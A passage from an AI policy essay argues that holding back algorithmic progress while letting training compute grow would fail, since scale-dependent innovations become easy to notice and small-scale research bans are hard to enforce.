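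The opposite policy would let compute grow while holding algorithms back. In *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, training runs grow from $10^{26}$ FLOP now to $10^{32}$ in 2035 while governments and companies slow algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work if important innovations depend on scale, because growth in compute makes them easier to notice. A crude transformer built today might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the difference would be visible without careful tuning.

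An innovation could go from barely detectable to obvious over the six orders of magnitude in the plan. A method with a gain of 1.1 at $10^{26}$ FLOP is hard to tell apart from a well-tuned baseline. If its gain grows as $C^{0.25}$, it reaches 35 at $10^{32}$ FLOP. Even at the slower rate that Tian and colleagues found for mixture-of-experts models, it would pass 4. Researchers would notice either gain in an ordinary comparison between two training runs, without having to look for it.

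A ban on research is also harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, which need large data centres that inspectors can find. The ban would have to cover much smaller projects. The original transformer was trained on a single machine with eight chips, so only a rule that covered experiments of that size could have stopped its invention. By 2035, a great many people would have the hardware to run such experiments.
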